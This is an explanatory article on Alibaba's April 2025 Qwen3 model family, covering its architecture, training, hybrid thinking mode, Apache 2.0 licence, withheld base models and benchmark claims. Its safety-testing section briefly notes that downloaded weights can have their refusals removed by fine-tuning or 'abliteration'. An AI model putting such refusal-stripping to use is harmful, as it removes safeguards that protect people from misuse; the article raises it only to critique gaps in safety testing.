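# Alibaba's Qwen3 release of April 2025: the models, the licence and the reception

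## What did Alibaba release, and how do the eight models differ?

Qwen3 is a family of eight large language models that the Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, released in April 2025. The models range in size from 0.6 billion (0.6B) to 235 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. All eight are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters and run the model on their own hardware, and all carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

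Alibaba released the models at 4:52 a.m. Beijing time on 29 April 2025, according to *Qwen3*, an article on Alibaba Cloud's developer site. It was still the afternoon of 28 April in the United States, so accounts of the release give either date. Alibaba (2025) announced that the models could be downloaded from Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers share models and code, and from ModelScope, roughly the Chinese equivalent of Hugging Face. Qwen's launch post also listed Kaggle, a data science site. People could use the Qwen Chat website without downloading anything. API access, which lets a program send requests to a model on Alibaba's servers, was to follow.

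Alibaba released the previous generation, Qwen2.5, on 19 September 2024, according to Qwen's release log on GitHub. The team had a separate model, QwQ-32B, for problems that need step-by-step reasoning, so a developer who wanted both quick answers and careful ones had to run two models. Alibaba also faced pressure from DeepSeek, a smaller Chinese company that had released its open-weight reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Ding (2025), in *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race*, described Chinese technology companies flooding the market with cheap AI services afterwards. Weeks before Qwen3, Alibaba had released another Qwen2.5 model that could process pictures, audio and video, but Qwen3 was text only, as the software developer Willison (2025) noted on release day in *Qwen 3 offers a case study in how to effectively release a model*.

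### The eight models

Six of the models are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token. The other two are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their names give the total and active counts, so "235B-A22B" means 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active at a time. The figures below come from the Qwen team's own *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Context length is how much text a model can take into account at once. Here, 32K means 32,768 tokens and 128K means 131,072.

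| Model | Type | Total parameters | Active per token | Layers | Experts (total / used per token) | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Dense | 0.6B | 0.6B | 28 | – | 32K |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Dense | 1.7B | 1.7B | 28 | – | 32K |
| Qwen3-4B | Dense | 4B | 4B | 36 | – | 128K (32K in the launch post) |
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 8B | 8B | 36 | – | 128K |
| Qwen3-14B | Dense | 14B | 14B | 40 | – | 128K |
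| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 32B | 32B | 64 | – | 128K |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 30B | 3B | 48 | 128 / 8 | 128K |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | MoE | 235B | 22B | 94 | 128 / 8 | 128K |

Qwen3-4B has two context figures because one is native and the other is extended. Qwen's Hugging Face page for the model lists 32,768 tokens "natively" and 131,072 with YaRN, a technique that rescales how a model encodes token positions so that it can handle longer inputs than it saw in training. NVIDIA's *Qwen3-235B-A22B* page gives the same two numbers for the flagship. The 128K figures in the table are therefore all extended lengths, while the launch post gave the native length for the 4B model.

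The extension works better in larger models. The Qwen3 Technical Report gives their scores on RULER, a test of finding information in long inputs. When the models answered directly, the 235B model's score fell from 97.7 on inputs of 4K tokens to 90.6 at 128K, while the 4B model's fell from 95.1 to 66.0. The 4B model scored 87.8 at 32K, which is probably its practical limit for long documents.

### Memory and computation

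A language model is a stack of layers, and in an MoE model most of each layer's parameters sit in separate blocks called experts. Each Qwen3 MoE layer has 128 experts, and a small routing component picks eight of them, about 6%, to process each token. The 235B model uses a larger share of its total parameters per token, 22B or about 9%, because some parts of the model, such as the attention mechanism that relates tokens to one another, run for every token.

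The router may pick a different set of eight experts for the next token, so all 128 have to be in memory. Willison first wrote that the MoE design reduces the memory a model needs, then corrected the post.

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the weights of the 235B model take up about 470 GB of memory, about seven times the 64 GB needed for the 32B model. But the 235B model does about a third less arithmetic per token. Generating a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, or about 44 billion operations for the 235B model and 64 billion for the 32B.

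At 16 bits per parameter, the 32B model needs about 64 GB of memory, which few people have to spare. Quantisation reduces this by storing each parameter with fewer bits, with some loss of quality. At 4 bits the 32B model shrinks to about 16 GB and the 235B model to about 118 GB, though real files are somewhat larger. The version of the 32B model that Willison downloaded through Ollama, a program for running models locally, was 20 GB, or about 5 bits per parameter, and it left room for other applications on a Mac with 64 GB of memory. Willison also expected the 0.6B and 1.7B models to run well on an iPhone. The 235B flagship needs too much memory for ordinary laptops even after quantisation, and LM Studio's *Qwen3 235B A22B* listing gives 134 GB as the minimum system memory.

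Qwen3-30B-A3B is the interesting model for a laptop. It needs about 15 GB of memory at 4 bits, almost as much as the 32B, but does around a tenth of the arithmetic per token and scores only slightly lower. On AIME'24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Yang and colleagues report 80.4% for the 30B-A3B and 81.4% for the 32B, averaged over 64 attempts per problem. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the 30B-A3B scores 62.6 and the 32B scores 65.7.

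Alibaba promoted the flagship as cheap to run on servers. Chen (2025) reported in *Alibaba Unveils Open-Source Qwen3 AI Series* that, according to a source at the company's cloud arm, the model needs four Nvidia H20 chips and a third of the video memory DeepSeek-R1 uses. The standard H20 has 96 GB, so four hold 384 GB. That is too little for the model at 16 bits but plenty at 8, so the claim presumably assumes some quantisation. The "third" matches the ratio of total parameters, 235B to R1's 671B, or 35%. Alibaba Cloud gave 35% as the ratio of *costs*, but this appears to be the same memory ratio.

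### Pre-training

Alibaba trained the models in two phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Alibaba published the base models for some sizes but not all.

Alibaba pre-trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens of text in 119 languages and dialects, up from 18 trillion tokens and 29 languages for Qwen2.5. Much of the added text came from its earlier models. Alibaba used Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images, to extract text from PDF-like documents and Qwen2.5 to clean it up, which yielded trillions of tokens. It then used Qwen2.5 and its mathematics and coding variants to generate trillions more as textbooks, questions with answers, and code.

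Yang and colleagues fed this material to the models in three stages:

1. Over 30 trillion tokens of general text, in sequences of 4,096 tokens, for language skills and general knowledge.
2. About 5 trillion tokens of higher-quality text, in sequences of the same length, with more science, mathematics, code and synthetic data.
3. Hundreds of billions of tokens in sequences of 32,768, three quarters of it from texts longer than 16,384 tokens. This stage gave the models their native 32K context.

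The team says that each dense base model from 1.7B up roughly equals a Qwen2.5 base model of about twice its size. The evidence is strongest for the 32B, which beat the previous generation's 72B model on 10 of 15 tests. Four of its five losses were on tests of broad knowledge, two in English and two multilingual, and the fifth was a narrow loss in mathematics. The gains were mostly in reasoning and code. A plausible explanation is that more and better data can teach a smaller model to reason as well as a larger one, while the facts a model stores still depend more on its number of parameters.

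### Post-training the two largest models

Only the 235B and the 32B went through the full post-training process, which had four stages.

Post-training began with what Yang and colleagues call a cold start, which was ordinary training on worked examples of long reasoning. The team collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science that had checkable answers, and discarded any that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could already solve without reasoning, on the grounds that such problems invite guessing. QwQ-32B then wrote several candidate solutions to each remaining problem, and the team filtered out those with wrong answers, heavy repetition, obvious guesswork or an inappropriate mix of languages. The team deliberately kept this stage short because it was meant only to establish a pattern of reasoning that later stages would improve.

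The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer the same problem many times and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If the model always succeeds or always fails on a problem, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from it. This helps explain why the team selected problems that were as hard as possible but still learnable for the model at that point. The final set had only 3,995 problems, but 170 training steps raised the 235B model's AIME'24 score from 70.1 to 85.1.

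At this point the model could reason at length but had not been trained to answer directly. The third stage, thinking mode fusion, taught it to do so by training it on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. The team took the examples with reasoning from the model's own output and filtered them for quality, so that further training would not degrade what it had just learned. The examples without reasoning covered a wider range of tasks, including coding, translation, creative writing and role-play.

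The last stage was reinforcement learning again, this time on more than 20 kinds of general task, such as following instructions, keeping to a format and using software tools. Most of these have no single correct answer that a program could check, so the team combined three sources of reward: fixed rules where they applied, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct comparing an answer with a reference answer, and a separate model trained on human preferences.

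### Distilling the other six

The other five dense models and the 30B-A3B learned from the 32B and the 235B through distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Each student first trained on finished answers that the teachers had generated in both modes. It then generated its own answers, and the team adjusted it to bring its predictions on that text closer to those of one of the teachers.

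"Closer" here means a lower Kullback–Leibler divergence. At each position, both models assign a probability to every possible next token, and training reduces the divergence between the two distributions. For distributions $p$ and $q$, the divergence is $\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, which equals zero only when they are identical. The student therefore gets a correction at every token, whereas reinforcement learning on checkable problems typically gives one score for the whole answer.

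Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters on the 8B model. They took a checkpoint that had already been through the first phase of distillation and trained it further in two separate ways, using only mathematics and coding problems. Its AIME'24 score rose from 55.0 to 67.6 with reinforcement learning, which took 17,920 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour), and to 74.4 with distillation, which took 1,800. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 42.0 to 52.9 with reinforcement learning and to 60.3 with distillation.

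Getting a better score with a tenth of the computation is a strong result, but it requires a teacher that has already been trained, and the 1,800 hours appear to cover only the student's side. The team also argues, on weaker evidence, that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve. The share of AIME'24 problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3% with distillation, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged. That gain is one extra problem on a 30-problem exam, and the 2025 exam showed a gain of the same size.

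### Two modes in one model

All eight models can answer in two modes. In thinking mode, the default, the model writes out its reasoning in a marked block before answering. In non-thinking mode, it answers directly.

Developers can turn reasoning off by setting `enable_thinking` to false. The software then starts the model's reply with an empty reasoning block, and the model continues as if it had finished reasoning. Users can also type `/think` or `/no_think` in a message, and the most recent instruction counts. In the example in Qwen's launch post, a user asks how many r's are in "strawberries", asks the same about "blueberries" with `/no_think`, and then turns reasoning back on to question the answer. The typed switch can fail because it relies on the model having learned to obey it. On the team's in-house test of such switching, the 32B model scored 88.7 after the fusion stage and 98.9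 after the final stage.

Turning thinking on makes a large difference on some tasks and very little on others. The 235B model scored 85.7 on AIME'24 with thinking on and 40.1 with it off. On Arena-Hard, which tests how well a model answers general requests, it scored 95.6 with thinking on and 96.1 with it off. Thinking slightly worsened results on RULER, a long-document test, and Yang and colleagues suspect that the extra text interferes with retrieval.

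A thinking budget, which caps the number of tokens the model may spend on reasoning, offers a middle ground between the two modes. Alibaba advertised that developers using its API could set the budget as high as 38,000 tokens. When the reasoning reaches the cap, the software cuts it off and inserts a sentence, written as if by the model, stating that time is limited and it must now answer from the reasoning so far. The model then answers. The team never trained it to work from unfinished reasoning and describes the ability as a by-product of learning both modes. In the team's tests of the 235B model on four benchmarks, scores rose smoothly as the budget grew.

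Putting both modes into one model lowered its scores on some benchmarks. Yang and colleagues tested the 32B in thinking mode after each of the last three stages. Its AIME'24 score fell from 83.8 after the reasoning stage to 81.9 after fusion and 81.4 at the end, while its LiveCodeBench score fell from 68.4 to 67.2 to 65.7. Over the same two stages, its score rose from 73.0 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and from 63.3 to 85.5 on an in-house test of tool use. The team guesses that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skill on hard problems, and writes that it chose to accept the trade-off.

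That trade-off was probably worthwhile for most users, since 2.4 points on AIME is less than one problem. Most of the AIME drop appeared at the fusion stage, but more than half of the LiveCodeBench drop came later, during general reinforcement learning. The comparison can't separate the effect of combining the modes from that of general reinforcement learning, because it doesn't include a thinking-only model that also went through the general stage. Qwen released separate thinking and non-thinking models that July.

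## What does the licence allow, and what did Alibaba hold back?

Apache 2.0 is a software licence from 2004 that lets anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute a work without paying for it, whatever their purpose or company size. All eight Qwen3 models carry it. In the launch post, Qwen announced the two MoE models in one sentence and the six dense models "under Apache 2.0 license" in a later one, so readers could think the licence covered only the dense models. Interconnects' *Qwen 3* (2025), a review by Nathan Lambert of the research institute Ai2, at first described only the smaller models as Apache-licensed. Lambert corrected this on 29 April, and Qwen now states on GitHub that the licence covers all its open-weight models.

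### What Apache 2.0 grants

The copyright licence lets people copy, change and share the weights. *How to make sense of the Apache 2 patent license* quotes the accompanying patent licence, which is worldwide and royalty-free. If Alibaba held a patent on part of Qwen3's design, it could not use that patent against someone for running the model. The patent licence covers only contributors' patents, so another company could still sue over its own. A user who files a patent suit claiming that the model infringes loses the patent licence.

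Otherwise both grants are permanent. Alibaba can choose different terms for its next model, but it can't withdraw these from people who already have Qwen3.

Under the standard notice in the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0*, Qwen3 comes "AS IS", without warranties of any kind. That matters more for a language model than for most software, because the model may give harmful advice or reproduce copyrighted text from its training data. If a publisher sued a company over text that Qwen3 had produced, the licence would not entitle the company to recover the cost from Alibaba.

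Apache 2.0 predates large language models and is a slightly awkward fit for model weights. A training algorithm sets the weights' values, so it is unclear whether copyright protects them. If it does not, the licence's conditions may be hard to enforce, but they are so light that a company has little reason to challenge them.

### Selling a fine-tuned Qwen3-14B

A firm could fine-tune Qwen3-14B on its own collection of contracts, keep the model on its own servers and charge law offices to send it requests. Because the firm wouldn't be distributing copies, the redistribution conditions wouldn't apply, and the firm wouldn't have to pay or credit Alibaba.

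If customers receive the model itself, the firm has to meet the four conditions in section 4 of the *Apache 2.0 License*:

1. Give every recipient a copy of the licence.
2. Put a prominent notice on any files it changed.
3. Keep the original copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices.
4. Pass on the credits in the NOTICE file, if the original came with one.

The firm can charge what it likes and keep its contracts and training code private. It can also put its own terms on the fine-tuned model, including a ban on further copying. BananaIP's *Apache License, Version 2.0* (2008) explains that the licence excludes trademarks, so the firm can't use Alibaba's name as branding. It should be able to say that the product is based on Qwen3-14B, but it can't call it an official Qwen model.

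In practice, the paperwork needed to comply with the licence fits on one page. Trillim's *Qwen3-14B-TRNQ* is a version of Qwen3-14B that Trillim compressed and repackaged for its own software. Its Hugging Face page lists those two changes, links to the licence and says that Alibaba Cloud has not endorsed the product. PixVerse's product documentation has a similar notice, which credits Qwen and warns that users bear any legal liability arising from the models.

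### Earlier Qwen licences and Llama 4

Alibaba had already released most of the Qwen2.5 models under Apache 2.0, with two exceptions. The 3B model had a research licence that ruled out commercial use without Alibaba's permission. The 72B model, the largest, came under Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), which resembles the licence Meta uses for its Llama models.

| | Qwen3 (Apache 2.0) | Qwen2.5-72B (Qwen licence) | Llama 4 (Meta's community licence) |
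|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs separate permission | Nobody | Commercial products with over 100 million monthly users | Companies that had over 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out |
| Credit | Keep existing notices | "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the documentation of models made with it | "Built with Llama" on products, and "Llama" at the start of derived models' names |
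| Limits on purpose | None | None beyond obeying the law | Meta's acceptable use policy |
| Which lawsuits end the licence | Patent suits over the model end the patent licence | Any intellectual property suit over the model or its output ends all rights | Same as the Qwen licence |
| Law and courts | Not specified | China, Hangzhou | California |

The user limits affect very few companies, but the Qwen licence's other terms affect more. Its conditions apply when a company makes the model available "as part of a product or service", so the contract firm would have obligations even if it ran the model only on its own servers. The credit rule also applies to developers who distribute a model trained on Qwen2.5-72B's output. A newspaper that used the 72B model and then sued Alibaba for training on its articles would lose the right to use the model. Under Apache 2.0, it could bring the same copyright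 suit and keep using Qwen3.

Alibaba Cloud could also terminate the older licence for any breach, and the user then had to delete the model. Meta also does not license its multimodal models, including both Llama 4 models released that month, to companies based in the European Union.

Lambert called Qwen3's terms far more permissive than Llama's, which seems right. For an ordinary company, the biggest gain is probably that its lawyers already know Apache 2.0, whereas they would have to read the Qwen and Llama licences from scratch and keep checking that the product still complied.

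### The two missing base models

Alibaba released six of the eight Qwen3 base models. It held back those for its two largest models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, as Lambert noted in a correction added to the review on 4 May. However, the launch post had offered the finished models "along with their pre-trained counterparts", and the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, published in May, describes all Qwen3 models as publicly accessible.

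The report nevertheless includes benchmark scores for both missing models. According to Yang and colleagues, the 235B base model beat DeepSeek-V3's base model on 14 of 15 tests with about a third of the parameters. The claim that the 32B matches the previous generation's 72B also rests on base-model scores. Nobody outside Alibaba can rerun those tests. A user asked for the two models partly for this reason in *Two of the base models are missing*, a post on the flagship's Hugging Face page.

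The lack of these base models also affects research on training. Anyone who wants to try their own post-training would normally start from a base model, because the finished model has already been through Alibaba's. Alibaba held back the base versions of the only two models that went through its full four-stage process. Outsiders can apply that process to a smaller Qwen3 base model, but they can't repeat it on the models Alibaba used.

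Alibaba doesn't seem to have changed its mind about withholding the base version of the 32B model. Users were still asking for it on the model's Hugging Face page around the end of 2025. Alibaba continued to use it for comparison, and in September 2025 advertised the base version of a newer model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, as better than Qwen3-32B-Base at a tenth of the training cost. That newer base model was missing too, and users quoted Alibaba's claim in *No base model*, a Hugging Face thread that ricardo-rei had started to ask for it.

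Neither the launch post nor the technical report gives a reason. A commercial motive is plausible because a strong base model would help a competitor build its own flagship, while the finished models are enough for most customers. The contract firm loses little, since it can fine-tune either the finished 14B model or its base version.

### Is Qwen3 open source?

Alibaba announced that all the Qwen3 models "are now open sourced". The technical report often calls them open-source too, but it also uses "open-weight", which is narrower and more accurate.

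The Open Source Initiative, the organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open source AI in October 2024. It asks for three things, all on terms that let people use, study, modify and share the system:

- **Parameters.** Qwen3 passes for the eight finished models and six of the base models.
- **Code.** The definition requires the complete code used to train and run the system. Code for running Qwen3 is public, in widely used libraries such as Hugging Face's Transformers. Alibaba did not include its pre-training code in the release. For fine-tuning, Qwen refers developers to general-purpose tools such as Axolotl and Llama-Factory.
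- **Information about the data.** Developers don't have to publish the data itself, but they must describe it well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. That includes where the data came from and how they selected and filtered it.

Qwen3 clearly fails the data test. Yang and colleagues give the total number of tokens, the broad categories of data and the models that generated the synthetic text, but not the sources or the proportions of the mixture. The description of training has similar gaps. For example, the team writes that it used experiments to predict the best learning rate and batch size for each model, but doesn't give the values. It also describes how it chose the 3,995 problems for reinforcement learning, but doesn't publish them in the report.

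Without the training data, outsiders have to guess what went into the models. Lambert noticed that Qwen3's written reasoning tends to begin with "Okay,", as DeepSeek-R1's does, and took this as a sign that Alibaba had trained on R1's output, which R1's licence permits. The technical report names Alibaba's own QwQ-32B as the source of the first reasoning examples and doesn't mention R1 as one. Both accounts could be true, since R1's text might have entered the training data through QwQ or web pages, but a shared opening word is weak evidence either way.

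Few well-known models meet the definition. Llama 4 doesn't, and its licence also restricts use. Ai2's OLMo models, which come with their training data and code, are much closer to the Open Source Initiative's standard. The distinction hardly matters to the contract firm, because it has the weights and the right to sell what it makes from them. But the missing data is a serious obstacle for a researcher trying to find out why the model behaves as it does, or whether its training data included a benchmark's questions.

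### Safety testing

The technical report also contains little about safety. In AI safety, "alignment" usually means getting a model to act as its developers or users intend, including not causing harm. Yang and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a category of five benchmarks that measure whether the model follows precise instructions, how well it answers general requests, and how well it writes.

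The main comparison of the flagship model uses 23 benchmarks, and none of them tests whether the model refuses dangerous requests, how easily a user can trick it into complying, or whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The appendix adds only long-document and multilingual tests. The closest thing to a safety result is CounterFactQA, an in-house test of whether the model recognises that a question rests on a false premise instead of inventing an answer. It measures reliability rather than misuse. The 32B model's score in thinking mode rose from 50.4 after the reasoning stage to 68.1 at the end of training.

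In the report, the team writes that an automated system labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of training text for attributes including safety, educational value and subject, and that the labels helped it filter and mix the data. The team doesn't state what counted as unsafe or how much text it removed for that reason.

Alibaba probably trained Qwen3 on what not to answer, although the technical report doesn't describe any such training. The launch post describes the last stage of training as partly meant to "correct undesired behaviors", without naming any. Chinese rules also require AI services to avoid politically restricted topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Developers choosing a model therefore have no results from Alibaba's report on this kind of training.

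Publishing the weights makes this gap more important. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block accounts and fix problems as they emerge, but it can't do this for copies that people have downloaded. Users can also remove a downloaded model's refusals by fine-tuning, or by "abliteration", which edits the weights to suppress them. Developers have made such versions of many Qwen models, and Apache 2.0 doesn't forbid it. Refusal tests of the original model therefore measure only part of the risk. Testing what the model can do without its refusals would be more useful.

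The release arguably added little danger, because anyone could already download DeepSeek-R1. The Qwen3 flagship in thinking mode scored 71.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, almost the same as R1's 71.5. If Qwen3 had no more scientific knowledge than R1, it probably gave attackers little new help. But GPQA doesn't measure practical help with weapons or hacking, and Qwen3 was ahead of R1 in coding and tool use. It also came in sizes that run on a laptop. Alibaba could have tested for added danger directly before release, but its technical report contains no sign that it did.

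### Later licences

Alibaba's next flagship, Qwen3-Max, was proprietary. Alibaba released it in September 2025 with more than a trillion parameters, and developers could use it only through the company's services. Alibaba continued to release other models under Apache 2.0, including Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and Qwen3.6 in April 2026, but kept models with names such as "Plus" and "Max" for its own cloud.

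In August 2026 Alibaba published the weights of the largest version of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, but under a new licence. Model providers with more than $50 million in revenue over 12 months must obtain a commercial licence from Alibaba. This requirement is likely to affect far more companies than the old limit of 100 million monthly users, and it seems aimed at cloud companies that would otherwise compete with Alibaba by selling access to the model. The downloadable version also lacks the cloud version's image input and non-thinking mode. Two days later Alibaba released the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which has both features, under Apache 2.0.

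Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026, and its licence terms are not yet clear.

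## Did Qwen3 match the leading models of its time?

Qwen3's flagship model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which were three to four months old when Qwen3 came out. It fell short of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released in March 2025, and o3, which OpenAI had released on 16 April.

Alibaba's own claim was looser than many readers assumed. In the launch post, Qwen wrote that the 235B model achieved "competitive results" in coding, mathematics and general capabilities against DeepSeek-R1, o1, o3-mini (a smaller OpenAI reasoning model), xAI's Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a phrase that could also describe a model that usually comes second. Fortune (2025) similarly reported that Alibaba said the models rivalled DeepSeek's on several fronts. But Chen reported that Qwen3 "can outperform competitors from Google and OpenAI", and OODA Loop's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3, a family of 'hybrid'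 AI reasoning models* said the company claimed to match, and sometimes beat, the best models from both.

### Alibaba's own scores

Five kinds of test carry most of the argument:

- AIME'24 and AIME'25 are the 2024 and 2025 papers of the American mathematics exam.
- LiveCodeBench uses recent programming contest problems, in this case from October 2024 to February 2025.
- A Codeforces rating estimates where a model would stand among the human competitors on a programming contest site.
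- BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model calls software tools correctly.
- GPQA-Diamond is the graduate-level science test.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives these scores for the flagship in thinking mode:

| Test | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | Grok-3 Beta | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 85.7 | 79.8 | 74.3 | 83.9 | 92.0 |
| AIME'25 | 81.5 | 70.0 | 79.2 | 77.3 | 86.7 |
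| GPQA-Diamond | 71.1 | 71.5 | 78.0 | 80.2 | 84.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 70.7 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 70.6 | 70.4 |
| Codeforces | 2056 | 2029 | 1891 | – | 2001 |
| BFCL | 70.8 | 56.9 | 67.8 | – | 62.9 |

The flagship Qwen3 model beat R1 on 17 of the 23 tests, o1 on 17 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 8. Grok-3 has only the four scores shown here, too few for a firm conclusion. The team left o3-mini out of this comparison but ran it at medium effort on the same 23 tests to compare it with Qwen3-32B. The flagship beat o3-mini on 19 of those tests, lost on three and tied on one.

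Some of the gaps are small. Gemini's lead on AIME'25 is worth about one and a half problems out of 30. Codeforces uses an Elo-style scale, on which a player rated $d$ points higher should win a fraction $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of games, so Qwen3's 55-point lead over Gemini is equivalent to winning about 58% of the time. Gemini's 12.9-point lead on GPQA-Diamond is much harder to dismiss, because it amounts to about 26 of the 198 questions.

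The flagship scored lower than R1, o1 and Gemini on four tests that depend heavily on knowledge: GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Redux (general academic knowledge) and two multilingual knowledge tests. Its best results came in mathematics, coding and tool use. The Qwen3 base models had shown the same pattern against Qwen2.5.

The row for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, looks wrong. The flagship scored 80.3, below the 32B (88.8), the 30B-A3B (89.5) and the 4B (81.0). I doubt that the 4B is better at logic than a model nearly 60 times its size, and the team doesn't explain the result. I would put more weight on the overall pattern than on any single row.

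### Missing rivals and test settings

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini 12 days before Qwen3, and neither appears in Alibaba's comparison tables. Alibaba had little time to add them to its launch post, but the technical report, published in May, also omitted them. SiliconANGLE (2025) nevertheless reported that Qwen3 had narrowly beaten o4-mini. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3 Takes On DeepSeek-R1* put the Qwen3 flagship behind o4-mini (set to high effort) on both LiveCodeBench and Codeforces.

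The test settings matter less, except possibly the thinking budget. The team let the models write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, or 38,912 on AIME, which is ordinary for reasoning models. The Decoder guessed at launch, in *Qwen3 series from Alibaba debuts with benchmark results matching top competitors*, that the results came from the highest thinking budget. The team also averaged 10 attempts at each GPQA question, which reduces the effect of luck.

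The models had up to eight attempts at each Codeforces problem. This is a reasonable way to calculate a rating, since human contestants can resubmit too, and it would favour Qwen3 only if its rivals had fewer attempts. On BFCL, when the team took rivals' scores from the public leaderboard, it used the better of two formats, which if anything favoured the rivals.

The altered LiveCodeBench prompt is the most likely to have helped Qwen3. The official prompt includes an instruction to return only the program, which the Qwen team removed in thinking mode so that models could reason more freely. The team doesn't say whether every rival got the same prompt. Gemini probably didn't, because its score is the one Google published. Qwen3 scored only 0.3 points above Gemini and 0.1 above Grok-3, so the result is best read as a three-way tie.

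VentureBeat highlighted Qwen3's lead over o1 and R1 on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to users' questions. That lead is weak evidence about reasoning, because the flagship scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard with thinking turned off.

### The claims for the small models

Qwen also claimed in the launch post that Qwen3-30B-A3B "outcompetes" QwQ-32B, Alibaba's earlier reasoning model, which uses about ten times as many parameters per token. Their scores were closer than that suggests. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 80.4 to QwQ-32B's 79.5 on AIME'24, but 1974 to 1982 on Codeforces. It won 13 of the 23 tests, tied two and lost eight. "Matches" would have been more accurate, and still impressive given how much less computation the new model uses per token.

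The bolder claim was that Qwen3-4B "can rival" Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model 18 times its size. That depends almost entirely on thinking mode, which the older model lacks:

| Test | Qwen3-4B, thinking off | Qwen3-4B, thinking on | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 25.0 | 73.8 | 18.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 21.3 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.7 | 55.9 | 49.0 |
| MMLU-Redux | 77.3 | 83.7 | 86.8 |
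| Tests won against the 72B, of 23 | 7 | 16 | – |

Comparing base models better separates the effect of pre-training from that of reasoning. Qwen3's 4B base model lost to Qwen2.5's 72B base model on all 15 tests but beat Qwen2.5's 7B on 14 of them. So better pre-training accounts for a gain of about one model size, and reasoning accounts for the rest of the improvement.

Reasoning also cancels much of the saving in computation. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, found in its *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) that the typical reasoning model used up to ten times as many tokens as the typical non-reasoning one. If the 4B generates ten times as many tokens as the 72B, an 18-fold saving per token shrinks to less than twofold per answer. The 4B still needs far less memory, which probably matters most to someone with a laptop.

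*Qwen3 Takes On DeepSeek-R1* also compared a Qwen3 model with thinking on to a non-reasoning model. It set the 4B's Codeforces rating of 1671 against 1134 for DeepSeek-V3. With thinking off, the 4B's rating is 842.

### Independent tests

Artificial Analysis combined seven tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and coding into its Intelligence Index. In its *State of AI* (2025), a May 2025 review of Chinese models, the Qwen3 flagship scored 62 in thinking mode, compared with 60 for the original R1, 68 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70 for o4-mini at high effort. *DeepSeek's R1 leaps over xAI, Meta and Anthropic* (2025), also from Artificial Analysis, lists scores of 62 for o1 and 70 for o3. The flagship was therefore level with o1 and slightly ahead of R1, but well behind the newest models from Google and OpenAI. Qwen3-32B's score of 59 is arguably more striking, because it was only one point below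 R1's and the model has about a twentieth of R1's total parameters.

The flagship did worse with thinking off, scoring 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 51. In Alibaba's tables, it had beaten Maverick on 15 of the 23 tests. The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. The index leans towards science, knowledge and coding, and Maverick had also led on GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Redux and LiveCodeBench in Alibaba's results.

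LLMbase and Dataconomy's *Qwen3 235B A22B (Non-reasoning)* repost Artificial Analysis's scores on individual tests, which can be set beside Alibaba's:

| Test | Thinking: Alibaba | Thinking: Artificial Analysis | Non-thinking: Alibaba | Non-thinking: Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 71.1 | 70.0 | 62.9 | 61.3 |
| AIME'24 | 85.7 | 84.0 | 40.1 | 32.7 |
| AIME'25 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 24.7 | 23.7 |
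| MATH-500 | 98.0 | 93.0 | 91.2 | 90.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 70.7 | 62.2 | 35.3 | 34.3 |

Most of Alibaba's scores are close to those in the independent test. The largest gap is on LiveCodeBench, where the independent test's score is 8.5 points lower in thinking mode but only 1.0 lower in non-thinking mode. Alibaba altered the prompt only in thinking mode, which may explain the gap. But MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, shows a smaller gap of the same kind with no reported prompt change, so differences in answer length or grading could also have contributed.

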